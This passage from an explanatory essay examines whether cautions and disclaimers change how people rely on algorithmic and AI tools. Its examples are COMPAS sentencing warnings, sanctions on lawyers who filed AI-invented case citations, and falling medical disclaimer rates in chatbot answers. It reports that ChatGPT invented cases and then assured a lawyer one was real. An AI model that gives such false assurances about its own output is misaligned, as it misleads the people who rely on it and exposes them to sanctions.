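A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that these cautions were unlikely to make judges meaningfully more skeptical, because the cautions do not indicate how serious each criticism is, and judges have little information to assess the program and are under pressure to use such tools. The psychology of bias correction supports the first point. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders reoffending knows the direction of the possible error but not its size, so cannot tell how far to discount a score. The other cautions are general and the same for every defendant.

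The validation caution could also go out of date once someone completed a Wisconsin study. The court anticipated this and said the list should change as new data became available.

As in Detroit, the ruling combined its cautions with limits on use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. An appeal court can check that explanation, but a judge influenced by a score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Nobody can verify that, and he may not have known himself. The students in the anchoring experiments similarly did not notice how much a number had changed their guesses.

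The effect of the cautions would be difficult to measure. They applied statewide, so there was no comparison group of Wisconsin judges who still received scores without them. A researcher could compare sentences before and after the ruling, but a weaker link between scores and sentences might only mean that judges trusted all scores less, accurate or not. To rule that out, the researcher would need to know which scores were wrong, which is hard to determine for defendants in prison because they have little opportunity to reoffend.

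### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers should be the easiest of these groups to protect, because a quick search reveals whether a case exists. In the best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed the brief mentioned earlier, which cited six invented cases. ChatGPT's opening screen at the time warned that it might occasionally produce incorrect information. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the court he had not realised it could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

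That lawyer could plead ignorance, but the publicity made the excuse much weaker for those who came after him. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers, in Formal Opinion 512, to check AI output as thoroughly as the task requires. Yet by November 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. In many of them the material came from people representing themselves, whom guidance for lawyers would not have reached.

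Warnings may have had some effect even though the number of cases has grown. If five times as many people used AI to write court filings and each was half as likely to leave in an invented citation, the number of incidents would still rise two and a half times. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a growing number of overreliance incidents, but their share of all reported AI incidents stayed about the same, which fits this pattern. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they now catch some they would once have missed.

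It is still puzzling that any lawyer skips the check. Suppose that 1 percent of citations are invented and that looking one up takes three minutes and always reveals the problem. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile if filing an invented case is worse for the lawyer than spending five hours on 100 checks. A sanction, an angry client and a damaged reputation are far worse than that. Lawyers who don't check may underestimate the error rate, expect not to get caught, or assume that a colleague has already looked. A general disclaimer addresses only the underestimated error rate.

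Some judges have made the warning part of court procedure. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. A certificate does not prove that anyone checked, but lawyers see it when they file, and it makes a named person responsible.

Other judges have increased the penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers at a large firm from a case over invented citations, reprimanded them publicly and ordered them to show her ruling to their other clients. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. She did not punish the firm, because she thought it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct, although those efforts had also failed.

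Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have generally treated false citations as a professional's failure to verify, not as an excusable fault of the tool. They also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Decisions like these make disclaimers a weaker legal defence, which gives organisations a reason to invest in checks as well.

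### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While courts were adding cautions, AI companies were removing some of theirs. Sonali Sharma and colleagues, in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), put medical questions and images to successive versions of well-known models and counted how often the answers included a medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that the AI is not a doctor.

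| Type of request | Earlier answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a disclaimer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical questions** | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| **Medical images** | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

These figures cover disclaimers inside the answers. They exclude permanent labels such as the line under ChatGPT's text box, which had no detectable effect on medical students' diagnoses. A disclaimer that came with about a quarter of answers could have been informative if the models had added it mainly where they were likely to be wrong, but the counts do not show whether they did.

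Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies had a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers. He thinks dropping them makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the products more. If he is right, disclaimers at least somewhat influenced whether people used a chatbot for health questions, though not necessarily whether they spotted its mistakes.

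The other records lack a comparison between people who saw a warning and people who did not. The change allows one, but the models also became more accurate over the same years, so any difference may not be due to the warning alone. If users followed more medical advice in 2025 than in 2022, some of the increase may have been justified by that improvement.
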